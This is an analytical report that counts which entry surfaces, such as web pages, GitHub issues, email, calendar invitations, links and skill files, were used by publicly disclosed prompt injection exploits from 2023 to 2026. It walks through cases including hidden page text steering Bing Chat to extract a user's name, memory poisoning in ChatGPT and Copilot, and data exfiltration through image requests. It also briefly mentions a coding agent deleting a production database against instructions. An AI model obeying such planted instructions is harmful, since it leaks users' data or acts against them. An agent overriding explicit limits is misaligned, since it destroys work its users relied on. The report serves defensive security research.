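# Which data surfaces publicly disclosed prompt injection exploits used, 2023 to 2026

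## How planted text reaches an AI system, and what a data surface is

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. Often the attacker does this without using the victim's assistant directly, by putting the text in an email, a web page, a shared document or a code repository, where it takes effect when the assistant reads it. Since early 2023 researchers have published many prompt injection attacks on named products, in papers, blog posts and security advisories. A disclosure is a public write-up that documents a working attack on a named system. Disclosures differ a good deal in where the attacker put the text.

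### One stream for instructions and data

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. Everything an assistant works with must be in that sequence: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and any outside content the software has fetched. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the model receives one long text, most of it written by a stranger and only a single line by the user.

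Older software had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field, and a careless program pastes them into its own query. The remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data to the database separately. Willison (2022) named prompt injection after SQL injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, published on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained a conflicting instruction. Developers were building products on GPT-3 by joining a fixed instruction to a customer's text, so any customer could override the instruction in the same way. Willison hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data. By April 2023 he had added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,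 with the models of the time.

The remedy for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a database engine distinguishes commands from data, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV ordering the system to approve it. He doubts that the vulnerability will ever be fully eliminated, and advises developers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

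Developers divide a current model's input into sections, each tagged with its role: system, user, the model's own reasoning, or tool output, which includes web pages. The model is supposed to use tool output as information but not follow instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these tags to tell roles apart. They trained small classifiers on models' internal states, using identical web text inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to text whose tag and style disagreed. Text that read like a user's request registered mostly as user text, even inside a tool tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest.

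Many planted instructions still fail. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The attack succeeded in 0–2% of runs on most models and 26% on one smaller model. When the researchers added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, it succeeded in 56–70% of runs on every model. They suspect that models resist mainly by recognising familiar attacks, which would explain why unfamiliar wording gets through.

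### Direct and indirect injection, agents and exploit chains

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system, as Goodside was. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in content that the victim's assistant reads. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes the two by what the attacker needs. Direct injection requires access to the system's input, while indirect injection requires control over a resource, such as a document or web page, that the system will read while it runs. A data surface is a kind of content that a model reads and an outsider may be able to write.

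An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, such as by sending mail, running code or browsing. A tool is a function in the surrounding software. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. Tool results bring in more text written by strangers, and an attacker can do only as much damage as the tools allow. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation calls this kind of attack on an agent "agent hijacking" and classifies it as a type of indirect prompt injection.

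An exploit chain is the series of steps from planted text to harm: the text enters the system, the model's behaviour changes, the system uses a tool, and harm results. A simple chatbot may cause harm through what it tells the user, without using a tool. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides the chain into seven stages, modelled on malware analysis. The first stage, initial access, begins when the attacker acts to place the text, for example by sending a calendar invitation or compromising a website, and ends once the text is in the model's input. A data surface describes this stage, while persistence and data theft belong to later ones.

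### The Bing Chat demonstration of 2023

The idea of indirect injection dates from early 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues named it in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built mock applications with simulated tools for search, email and memory, then tried the attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Bing Chat could also appear in a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the open page if the user had turned that feature on.

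The researchers put instructions in an HTML comment, a part of a page's source that browsers do not display, and opened the page in Edge. The model received the comment with the rest of the page. In one session, a researcher playing an ordinary user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user mentioned being a journalist, it asked about pen names and real names. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposedly exclusive website, with a personal code based on that name. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker's site as part of the address.

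The planted text for that session set a goal but specified no technique or topic, so the model produced the small talk and the exclusive website unaided. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, a prompt meant to free a model from its rules. This defence did not cover the open page, so instructions that would have ended a conversation when typed in the chat box worked when they were in the page.

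The test by Greshake and colleagues is only a demonstration, since they did not measure a success rate. They kept their pages in local files to avoid leaving live injections on the public web, so the test did not cover how an attacker would get a victim to open the page. They thought the attack would also work on live pages, and mentioned users who were already writing instructions for Bing Chat into their personal pages. Willison's *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* drew attention to a public demonstration on 1 March 2023.

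Other surfaces gave weaker or more artificial results. The team tested GitHub Copilot, a code-completion assistant, by putting instructions in a comment in a software package. The effect depended heavily on context and was much weaker inside larger programs. In the email attack, a message caused an assistant to send copies of that message to everyone in the address book. The team ran this attack only on a mock application because it had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

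### Who can write there, and whose assistant reads it

In the Bing Chat case, the web page was useful to an attacker because anyone can publish one and any visitor's assistant may read it. A full description of any data surface therefore includes who can write to it and whose assistant may read it, as well as the kind of content. Kinds of content that look alike can differ sharply in who writes and whose assistant reads them.

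*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a census of hidden text on the code-hosting site GitHub, gives the example of a README, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. The project's maintainers write it, and visitors' agents read it, such as a coding assistant told to add the project's library to a program. An attack in a README therefore harms visitors, and it normally requires a maintainer who is willing to attack the project's own users. An outsider might still manage to alter a popular project's documentation, a possibility that Greshake and colleagues considered for code assistants.

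An issue is a public thread in which people report a bug or ask for a change. Anyone with a GitHub account can open one on a public project, so an attacker needs only an account to target the project. The agents that read issues belong to the project's maintainers and sort new reports, review proposed changes or write fixes. Many hold credentials that allow changes to the repository, and some can run commands on a machine that also holds the project's secrets. Nakibly and Babo call this a confused-deputy setting, the security term for a program with privileges that acts on behalf of someone who lacks them. A README and an issue may sit in the same repository and contain the same words, so a label such as "GitHub" hides the differences that matter most to an attacker, namely what access the attack requires and who its victim is.

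Permission to write also depends on how an organisation sets up its system. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, compares an instruction emailed from outside a company with the same instruction emailed by an employee. Both emails reach the same inbox, but a system that trusts internal mail may restrict the outsider's message and let the employee's through. The user's request matters too. If a document contains a line about sending a report to some address, an agent asked to summarise the document should treat the line as content, while an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions should follow it.

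### Entry, carrier, store and exit

Write-ups often don't distinguish between four facts about an attack: where the text entered, what form it took, where the system stored it, and how data left the system. This report counts exploits only by entry surface, which is the data surface where the attacker first placed the text.

The carrier is the form of the planted text, such as plain text, an HTML comment, an image or a file. The Bing Chat tests used an HTML comment, and the news site Vice described text in 0-point type in its report on the research. These are two carriers on the same entry surface. Brodt and colleagues make the same distinction when they treat images and audio as a type of injection alongside text, rather than as a further attack vector.

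Planted text can also lead a model to more planted text. In one mock-up by Greshake and colleagues, a short comment on a Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein made the model search for a keyword, and the search returned a second, longer set of instructions. The entry surface is the Wikipedia page, because the victim's question led the model there and the comment triggered the rest of the attack.

A store is a place where the system keeps injected instructions and reads them again later. Chang and colleagues discuss an attack on the memory of Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an ordinary-looking document, also about Einstein, written by the attacker. Copilot summarised the document as the user had asked, then asked whether the summary was helpful. Either answer caused Copilot itself to save the attacker's instruction to its memory, where it influenced later conversations. The distinction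 between the document and the memory matters to defenders because deleting the document does not clear the memory, and a saved rule may later look like trusted guidance.

The exit is the route by which data leaves. In the first Bing Chat attack, the user had to click a link. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a security blog's account of another attack on the same product, describes an exit that needed no click. Text on a web page again took over the assistant, but the browser automatically requested an image whose address contained the stolen data. Chang and colleagues describe a more unusual exit. An instruction in a spreadsheet cell made an assistant print characters that the macOS Terminal program turned into a network lookup containing data from other rows.

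| Attack | Entry surface | Carrier | Store | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat sidebar (Greshake and colleagues) | Web page | HTML comment | None | Link that the user clicks |
| Bing Chat image request (Embrace The Red) | Web page | Text on the page | None | Automatic image request |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot memory (Chang and colleagues) | Document | Visible text | Copilot's memory | None described |
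| Terminal lookup (Chang and colleagues) | Spreadsheet | Visible text in a cell | None | Network lookup |

Attack names are a poor guide to the entry surface. Chang and colleagues label the last two cases "M365 Copilot Memory" and "MAC Terminal DNS", after the memory store and the exit route respectively. Sorting disclosures by title would put the first under memory and the second under network traffic, even though both attackers put their text in an office file.

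## Choosing which disclosures to count and assigning each to a surface

Titles mislead, so anyone counting attacks by entry surface has to read each write-up and apply fixed rules to it. The result depends on which attacks the compiler considered, which ones they left out, and where they put an attack that fits two categories. These choices are hard to see in a finished table. It is best to write the rules down before classifying any attacks, because a compiler who can already see the totals may be tempted to change the rules.

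### Step 1: Compare the sources

Several public collections list attacks or flaws, though none was made to count data surfaces. Brodt and colleagues compiled a table of known attacks for *The Promptware Kill Chain*. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published the Month of AI Bugs, a series of write-ups listed in order in the blog's *Wrap Up*. The other collections come from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It surveyed the security advisories of open-source agent projects and gathered incident records for its 2026 Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks. It also publishes regular round-ups of exploits. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports the survey's figures, and *OWASP LLM Top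 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the software-security company Invicti, reports those for the Top 10.

| Collection | Compiler | Size | Period or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of known attacks | Brodt and colleagues | 36 rows | February 2023 to January 2026 |
| Month of AI Bugs | Johann Rehberger (Embrace the Red) | 29 posts | August 2025 |
| Advisories per project | OWASP, figures from Help Net Security | 53 projects; 118 advisories in the top five | Snapshot, April 2026 |
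| Top 10 incident records | OWASP, figures from Invicti | 7,714 records, 6,639 of them classifiable | Published August 2026 |
| Exploit round-ups | OWASP | A handful of cases each; six for April to June 2026 | January 2025 to September 2026 |

The table by Brodt and colleagues is the only one of these that runs from 2023 to 2026 and has a column for how each attack got in. They call the attacks prominent but don't say how they chose them. They also argue that prompt injection has grown from short attacks into long ones resembling malware, which a long attack illustrates better than a simple leak. Their counts of attacks with four or more stages are inconsistent. The abstract gives at least 21 and the introduction at least 15, while their summary by period adds up to 22. Anyone using the table should count from its rows instead of copying totals from the text.

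Rehberger's posts are easy to compare because they are all first-hand accounts by one author. But they reflect what he chose to test that month, and 12 of the 15 products named in their titles are coding agents or coding assistants.

Advisories and CVE records come from vendors and from the researchers who report flaws to them. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue gives each flaw a public identifier. In OWASP's survey of 53 projects, those with the most advisories were the workflow platform n8n (57), Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11). More than half of the projects are coding agents. The survey used data from GitHub repositories, according to VPNCentral's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, so it leaves out hosted products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

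These figures cover security flaws of every kind, and they rise when people search for flaws. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tool that audited five open-source agents, including Roo-Code, in about 40 minutes each. It found 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have CVE identifiers. That is nearly nine per agent from a single team, compared with 11 advisories for Roo-Code in OWASP's whole survey. The flaws included path traversal, which gives access to files outside a permitted folder, and server-side request forgery, which makes a server send requests on an attacker's behalf. The audit considered malicious users as well as planted text, so a CVE identifier does not show that an attack used indirect injection. Some findings also earn a bug bounty but never receive a CVE, so the absence of one proves little.

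OWASP's Top 10 records are far more numerous but hard to use for this purpose. OWASP (2026) refers only to "thousands of real-world incidents" in its announcement of the list; the exact figure of 7,714 comes from accounts of the document itself. ReversingLabs, citing OWASP's Steve Wilson, reports that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that the project built classifiers for them. The classifiers sorted incidents by type of risk, and one of the ten risks, misinformation, has nothing to do with where an attacker put a piece of text.

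Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by these records alone. It stayed first because a vote among practitioners carried three-quarters of the weight. OWASP attributes the low ranking in the records to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard on prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach the databases. Another reason may be that vulnerability databases describe the fault in the software, so an injection that ends in path traversal may well be listed as path traversal. If so, searching the databases for "prompt injection" would miss relevant attacks as well as return irrelevant ones.

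OWASP's round-ups are selections, and OWASP doesn't claim they are complete. OWASP (2025) says the spring 2025 round-up draws on online sources and direct reports, and mixes documented exploits with research. OWASP lists the first round-up of 2026 as running to 11 April and the second as starting on 1 April, so an attack from early April could appear in both.

The 36-row table is the best base for a count over the whole period. The other collections are useful for checking its rows and finding attacks it lacks.

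### Step 2: Decide what qualifies

The count includes only indirect prompt injection that someone has shown to work. The attack must affect a named, deployed system, and the planted text must come from someone other than the user. The write-up must be first-hand and demonstrate an effect.

The requirement for a named system excludes attacks on mock-ups, such as the email assistant that Greshake and colleagues built for their tests, but keeps their work on Bing Chat. A few rows in the table by Brodt and colleagues give the target only as "email assistants", a "GenAI-powered app" or a multi-agent system. The compiler needs to check the write-up before rejecting a row like these, because the write-up may name specific products.

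Requiring the injected text to come from a third party excludes direct injection. The most notable exclusion is the Freysa case of November 2024, in which someone messaged an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, posed as an administrator, and obtained $47,000. Brodt and colleagues call it the first real-world financial impact from an attack of this kind, but it involved no data surface. The same rule excludes ArtPrompt, which hides forbidden words in pictures made of typed characters.

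This rule also excludes many events that appear in reports on AI security but did not involve prompt injection. Help Net Security describes a package called postmark-mcp, a malicious server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which agents connect to outside tools and data. Its makers released fifteen harmless versions and then added a line of code that stole data. The attack used no text aimed at a model. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing, but no attacker was involved.

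The demonstration rule counts attacks that somebody made work on a product and excludes hypothetical ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) contains both. It begins with a hypothetical email that tricks an agent into forwarding tax documents, and later describes an attack that qualifies. OpenAI had trained a model to search for injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. The model could try a draft in a simulator, get back the agent's simulated response, and revise the draft. One injection it found was an email telling the agent to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

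OpenAI published the resignation email attack as a demonstration. Its own automated attacker found the exploit, and the company used it to harden the product, so a secondary list that presents it as a real attack is mistaken. It still belongs in a count of disclosures, under email, because OpenAI showed the effect on a named product, but not in a count of victims. A separate column for who carried out the attack (an outside researcher, the vendor or a criminal) prevents this confusion.

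This report counts only first-hand write-ups, which excludes news stories, list entries and later studies of known attacks. For example, EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed one crafted email and no click from the user, has both a CVE number and an academic case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral). The case study is a good source of detail, but it covers the same flaw, so it gets no entry of its own.

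### Step 3: Choose the unit and the date

A compiler can count write-ups, flaws or products, and the totals can differ widely. The Month of AI Bugs, for example, is one project with 29 posts on 15 named products, and the paper that came out of it, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports over two dozen vulnerabilities. In the table by Brodt and colleagues, five of the posts have their own rows and a sixth row has the paper's title.

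Merging those six rows into one would make the series 1 of 31 entries, or about 3%. Giving every post its own row would make it 29 of 59, or almost half. Coding agents and the surfaces they read would then dominate the table, only because the unit of counting had changed.

The posts also vary in what they cover. One describes several ways the coding agent Devin can leak secrets. Another is about a failure to check file paths properly in a file-access server made by Anthropic. This is a conventional software bug and may not qualify under step 2. Counting posts gives each of these the same weight as a post on a single injection.

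Individual attack texts would be an even worse unit to count. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model, one producing 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tried three new attacks on it. At its worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version on 11. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, because a tool that finds a successful trick tends to reword it. The test was small and used tasks picked because they were easy to break, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern.

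The most useful unit to count is one exploit chain against one product, so two posts about the same chain count once, and a post that documents two separate chains counts twice. An attack that spreads from one product to another still counts once, with every affected product listed in the record.

This unit also helps to catch duplicates. The row named after *Agentic ProbLLMs* describes a web page that made Anthropic's computer-use agent run an attacker's code. An earlier row, dated October 2024, has the same target, entry point and kind of outcome. The two rows may describe the same demonstration, or the later attack may have got past a new defence. Finding out requires reading both write-ups.

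Dates cause similar trouble, because the discovery of a flaw, the report to the vendor and publication may be months apart. *Agentic ProbLLMs* was presented at six conferences between August and December 2025 and published as a paper on 25 February 2026. AgentHopper, a demonstration of a self-spreading attack on coding agents, was the last post in Rehberger's August series, but Brodt and colleagues date it December 2025. Their table has eight rows for August, four of which match Rehberger's posts, and moving AgentHopper to August would add a ninth.

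Dating each disclosure by its first publication is the practical choice, because nearly every write-up has a publication date and many omit the date of discovery. For example, OpenAI's post on the resignation email is dated 22 December 2025 but doesn't include the date the automated attacker found the exploit. However, publication dates cluster around conferences and themed series, so a month with many disclosures may reflect the security profession's calendar more than any change in the products. The compiler should also record any earlier dates a write-up gives.

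### Step 4: Code the entry surface, carrier and store separately

The "Initial Access" column in the table by Brodt and colleagues mixes surfaces with other kinds of entry. "Received email" is a surface, but "Image (hidden text)" is a carrier and doesn't specify where the image came from, and "Untrusted content" could be almost anything. Copying the column would create overlapping categories, so an image on a web page could be counted under images or under web pages.

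The compiler needs a fixed list of surfaces. Email, calendar invitations, shared documents, chat messages, business records, web pages, links, repository content, tool descriptions and skills will cover most disclosures. The coder assigns each disclosure to the surface that held the attacker's text when a model first read it, and records the carrier and the store in separate columns.

| Case | Entry surface | Carrier | Store |
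|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue fetched through an MCP server | Repository content (issue) | Text | None |
| Calendar invitation that arrives by email | Calendar invitation | Text in the event | None |
| Skill disguised as a .docx | Skill | .docx file | None |
| Image on a web page | Web page | Image | None |
| Link that carries a prompt | Link | Text in the address | None |
| Web page that plants a rule in an assistant's memory | Web page | Text | Assistant's memory |
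| Write-up naming several surfaces | The one used in the demonstration | As demonstrated | As demonstrated |

When an agent fetches a GitHub issue through an MCP server, the issue is the entry surface. The server only delivers the issue, and the attacker doesn't need to control the server. OWASP (2025) lists the best-known attack of this type, the GitHub MCP exploit, under supply-chain vulnerabilities in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications. That category suits a list organised by risk, because the connection is part of what makes the agent vulnerable, but in a count of surfaces it would hide that anyone with a GitHub account could have written the text. If the attacker instead runs the server and puts instructions in a tool description, the text given to a model to describe what a tool does and how to call it, then the tool description is the entry surface.

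An exploit's surface is the place where the assistant reads the planted text. *Invitation Is All You Need* describes an August 2025 attack on Google Assistant that planted text in a calendar invitation. The invitation may reach the victim by email, so the surface is the calendar if the assistant reads the event there, and email if it reads the notification in the inbox. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, the attacker filled in a public web form for sales enquiries. The form created a customer record, which the agent then read, so the surface is a business record.

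A skill is a file of instructions, often with code, that a user installs to teach an agent a task. Brodt and colleagues list a January 2026 attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, that came in through a skill file with the extension .docx. Coders should classify this file by its role, as a skill, rather than by its file type, as a document. People give an agent documents to read and skills to follow, so the two need different defences.

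When an injection is in an image on a web page, the surface is the web page, because the attacker had to publish or alter a page. An image that the user uploads directly is harder to classify. The table describes the October 2023 demonstration against GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, only as hidden text in an image. Unless the write-up shows how an outsider's image would reach the user, the surface should be coded as "user-supplied file, origin unknown".

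A link counts as the surface when its web address contains the injected prompt. In the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, the instructions were in a part of the address that the assistant treats as the user's question. HashJack put them after the # sign, in a part that the browser normally doesn't send to the website, so an attacker can add text to a legitimate site's address without changing the site. In both attacks the link is the surface even if the victim received it by email, because the assistant didn't have to read the email. If a link only leads to a page with planted text, the surface is the web page. Reprompt meets the third-party rule because the attacker wrote the text, even though Copilot handles it as if the user had typed it.

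In the ZombAI attack on ChatGPT in October 2024, a web page planted instructions in the assistant's memory that made it fetch new commands from GitHub issues. The web page is the entry surface and the memory is the store. ChatGPT read the issues only after the attack had succeeded, so they count as neither. A coder who skims the write-up and sees GitHub mentioned could easily misfile the attack under repositories.

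The store column should list only places the system copied the instructions to, such as the memory in the ZombAI attack. Text that stays in a mailbox is still where the attacker put it, so coding the mailbox as both surface and store would record the same fact twice. Brodt and colleagues use a broader definition, which is reasonable for studying how long an attack lasts. They count an attack as persistent if the planted text stays in a mailbox, calendar or document collection and the assistant may retrieve it again.

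Some write-ups name several surfaces. The row for a code-execution flaw in GitHub Copilot lists source code, an issue or a web page as the way in, and the row for GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, lists a document, a calendar entry or an email. Researchers often test an attack on one surface and then list every other surface where it should work. The coder should enter the surface used in the demonstration and note the rest in a separate column. If several were demonstrated, each can receive an equal fraction, so GeminiJack would add a third to each of its three surfaces. Giving each a full point would make the surface totals add up to more than the number of attacks. If the write-up doesn't make clear which surface was used, the coder should enter "unspecified".

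### Step 5: Check that a second person gets the same answer

Even with these rules, some decisions require judgement. To check them, two people usually code every disclosure independently and then compare their answers. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of disclosures to which both gave the same code.

Percentage agreement flatters coders when there are few categories or one of them is very common, because two people guessing would often match. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

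κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder used each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The example below uses invented numbers for 40 disclosures and three surfaces.

| Invented data | Coder B: email | Coder B: web page | Coder B: repository | Total |
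|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: email | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Coder A: web page | 1 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| Coder A: repository | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 14 | 15 | 11 | 40 |

The two coders chose the same surface for the cases on the diagonal, 12 + 11 + 9 = 32 of 40, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.80. Chance agreement is the product of the two coders' shares for each surface, summed across surfaces, which gives (14 × 14 + 14 × 15 + 12 × 11) / 40² = 538 / 1,600, or about 0.34. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.70.

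Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are only two categories, "web page" and "other", and each coder chooses "web page" 35 times out of 40. They agree on 31 web pages and one other case. Observed agreement is still 80%, but the agreement expected by chance is 78%, so kappa falls to about 0.09. This is little evidence that the coders can tell the two categories apart. A published count should therefore include the full grid as well as the kappa.

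The grid also shows where the rules are weak. If most disagreements are between email and calendar invitations, the two people should fix the definition of one of them and then both recode those cases. Small differences in kappa mean little with so few disclosures, since changing a single answer in the first example moves it by roughly 0.04. This form of kappa also requires exactly one code per disclosure, so an attack split into fractions has to be coded as "several surfaces" for the calculation.

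Someone who uses classifiers to label thousands of records, as OWASP did, can run the same check by labeling a random sample by hand and computing kappa between the hand labels and the classifiers' labels.

Two coders can agree closely and still share a mistake. If both work from the 36-row table, they will both copy its wrong date for AgentHopper, December 2025, so they need to code from the original write-ups.

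## The count for 36 documented attacks, February 2023 to January 2026

By this report's own coding, web pages and repository content are the most common entry surfaces among the 36 attacks in Brodt and colleagues' table. Coding from the table's "Initial Access" column alone gives eight attacks through web pages and five through repository content. Checking ten of the rows against fuller accounts of the attacks changes the count to seven through web pages and eight through repository content.

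### The tally

| Entry surface | Coded from the table's wording | After checking ten rows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository content | 5 | 8 | GitHub issue that made GitHub Copilot add a backdoor |
| Web page | 8 | 7 | Hidden text on a page read by ChatGPT's search |
| Direct prompt | 4 | 4 | Freysa |
| Email | 3 | 3 | EchoLeak |
| Link | 2 | 2 | HashJack |
| Business record | 2 | 2 | ForcedLeak |
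| Chat message | 1 | 1 | Message read by Slack's AI assistant |
| Calendar invitation | 1 | 1 | *Invitation Is All You Need* |
| Shared document | 1 | 1 | Document uploaded to Notion AI |
| Skill | 1 | 1 | Claude Cowork |
| Tool description | 1 | 1 | Malicious MCP server |
| User-supplied image | 1 | 1 | GPT-4V |
| Several surfaces | 5 | 4 | GeminiJack |
| No surface named | 1 | 0 | Attack on Devin that opened a port |
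| **Total** | **36** | **36** | |

The table includes the four direct prompts so that its total matches the source, though they would not qualify under the rules in step 2 because no outsider planted any text. The two attacks that used business records are ForcedLeak, which began with a web form, and AgentFlayer, in which a support ticket reached the code editor Cursor through the ticketing system Jira.

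The check changed the coding of four of the ten rows. The other 26 are still coded from the table's wording. Most of them have a specific entry, such as "Calendar invite", so they are less likely to be wrong, but reading every write-up would probably change a few more.

### The rows that moved

The ChatGPT ZombAI attack belongs under repository content, because the coding rule goes by the demonstration. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, the original write-up, says a website, an image or a PDF could deliver the first infection, but the demonstration used a GitHub issue. Brodt and colleagues give the entry point as a web page, and the worked example in step 4 wrongly followed their table. The later GitHub issues still don't count, because they only supplied new commands.

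Two more of the changed rows concern Devin, Cognition's coding agent. The table lists a browsed website as the entry point for an attack that made Devin run malware. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, the user asks Devin to look into a GitHub issue that mentions a support tool. Devin follows the link to the attacker's site, which leads it to download the malware. Devin first read the attacker's text in the issue, so this row also moves to repository content. Someone who sees the issue as only a pointer to the website could reasonably leave the row unchanged. Rehberger found that sending Devin through the website was more reliable but not essential, because Devin also followed instructions placed directly on GitHub.

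For the other Devin attack, which exposed the agent's files to the internet, the table gives only "Untrusted content". Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* describes an attacker putting the injected text on a website that Devin visits during its research. This adds one attack to the web page count.

The last change is to an attack that made GitHub Copilot run commands on a developer's computer. The table lists its surface as source code, an issue or a web page, but according to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the demonstration used a source code file "because it's easiest to test with". The row therefore moves from "several surfaces" to repository content, though ease of testing has little to do with where a real attacker would put the text.

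### Rows that stayed put

Some rows kept their code but could easily have received another. SpAIware, an attack from 2024, stored spying instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* demonstrates it with a website and also mentions an untrusted document. In Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024), the user opens a web link that hosts a malicious image. An earlier version of the paper by Brodt and colleagues describes a shared Google Doc. The attack could therefore be coded as a web page, an image or a document, depending on the account. It is coded as a web page here because the demonstration used one.

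*IdentityMesh* (Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg, 2025) describes three attack scenarios against agents that are logged in to several services at once. In two of them, a message sent through a company's contact form or a bug report becomes a support ticket. In the third, Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, reads a GitHub issue, copies the user's latest private email and posts it as a comment on the issue. Only the third scenario involves a named, deployed product, so the row counts as repository content. Brodt and colleagues also list a GitHub issue in their current table, but the earlier version of their paper lists a received ticket, which would fall into a different category even though both versions draw on the same write-up.

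Four other rows were simpler. Embrace The Red reports that a comment or an advertisement on a web page could trigger the Bing Chat image request, so the attacker didn't need to own the page. In Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot searched for more of the user's messages because an email it was analysing contained an instruction to do so. Cloud Security Alliance's *Reprompt* confirms that the attack needed a single click on a genuine Microsoft link. Radware's *ZombieAgent* demonstrates one attack on ChatGPT by email and another by shared file, so "several surfaces" is accurate. The rule in step 3 counts exploit chains, so this write-up should be two entries, one for email and one for documents. It remains one here because the aim is to code the list as it stands.

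The definition of repository content matters as much as any of these corrections. In the ZombAI and Comet cases, an assistant opened a GitHub issue in a browser, like any other web page. The ZombAI attacker used his own repository, so he needed nobody's permission to write there. Counting these two issues as web pages would put web pages ahead again, by nine to six. This report classifies by the kind of content, regardless of how the assistant reaches it, so both issues count as repository content. A defender deciding which websites a browser agent may open would have good reason to count them as web pages instead.

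### Other ways to count the same rows

The next table shows how the three largest surfaces fare under different rules. Each version changes one thing.

| Version | Web page | Repository content | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table's wording | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| After checking ten rows | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| GitHub issues opened in a browser count as web pages | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Every surface in the table's wording counts | about 10 | 7 | 6 |
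| Without laboratory studies and a near-duplicate | 5–6 | 8 | 2 |
| Without Johann Rehberger's attacks | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Excluding the four direct prompts changes the shares but none of these counts. Repository content rises from 22% of attacks (8 of 36) to 25% (8 of 32), and web pages rise from 19% to 22%.

Counting every surface that a row mentions raises email's total the most, from three to six. But this method can inflate the totals of surfaces that researchers list only as possibilities. Radware demonstrated its attacks by email and file, then named Slack, Microsoft Teams, Jira, GitHub and other services as places where an attacker could also plant instructions. If Brodt and colleagues had copied that list into their table, one write-up would have added a point to half a dozen surfaces. Dividing one point per row equally among the row's surfaces keeps email's total below five.

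The laboratory studies are the three rows from step 2 that describe the target only in general terms. Removing them lowers the email count by one and the web page count by at most one, depending on how one codes the study of a multi-agent system. The near-duplicate is the row named after *Agentic ProbLLMs*, which has the same target and entry point as an attack from October 2024. The slides for the talk of that name revisit Devin and the Month of AI Bugs, so at least part of the talk repeated earlier work. Merging the two rows lowers the web page count by one more.

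Other pairs look similar but should count as separate attacks. SpAIware and ZombAI both wrote to ChatGPT's memory, but OpenAI had closed the route SpAIware used to send data out, so Rehberger had to find a new one for ZombAI. The two Devin attacks were reported to Cognition on the same day, 6 April 2025, but used different tools and caused different harm.

### Combining surfaces into groups

The number of categories also affects the ranking. Email, calendar invitations, documents, chat messages and business records are all workplace content that an assistant reads. Each looks minor on its own, but together they account for ten attacks, more than either web pages or repository content. The ten include GeminiJack and ZombieAgent, which used more than one of these surfaces.

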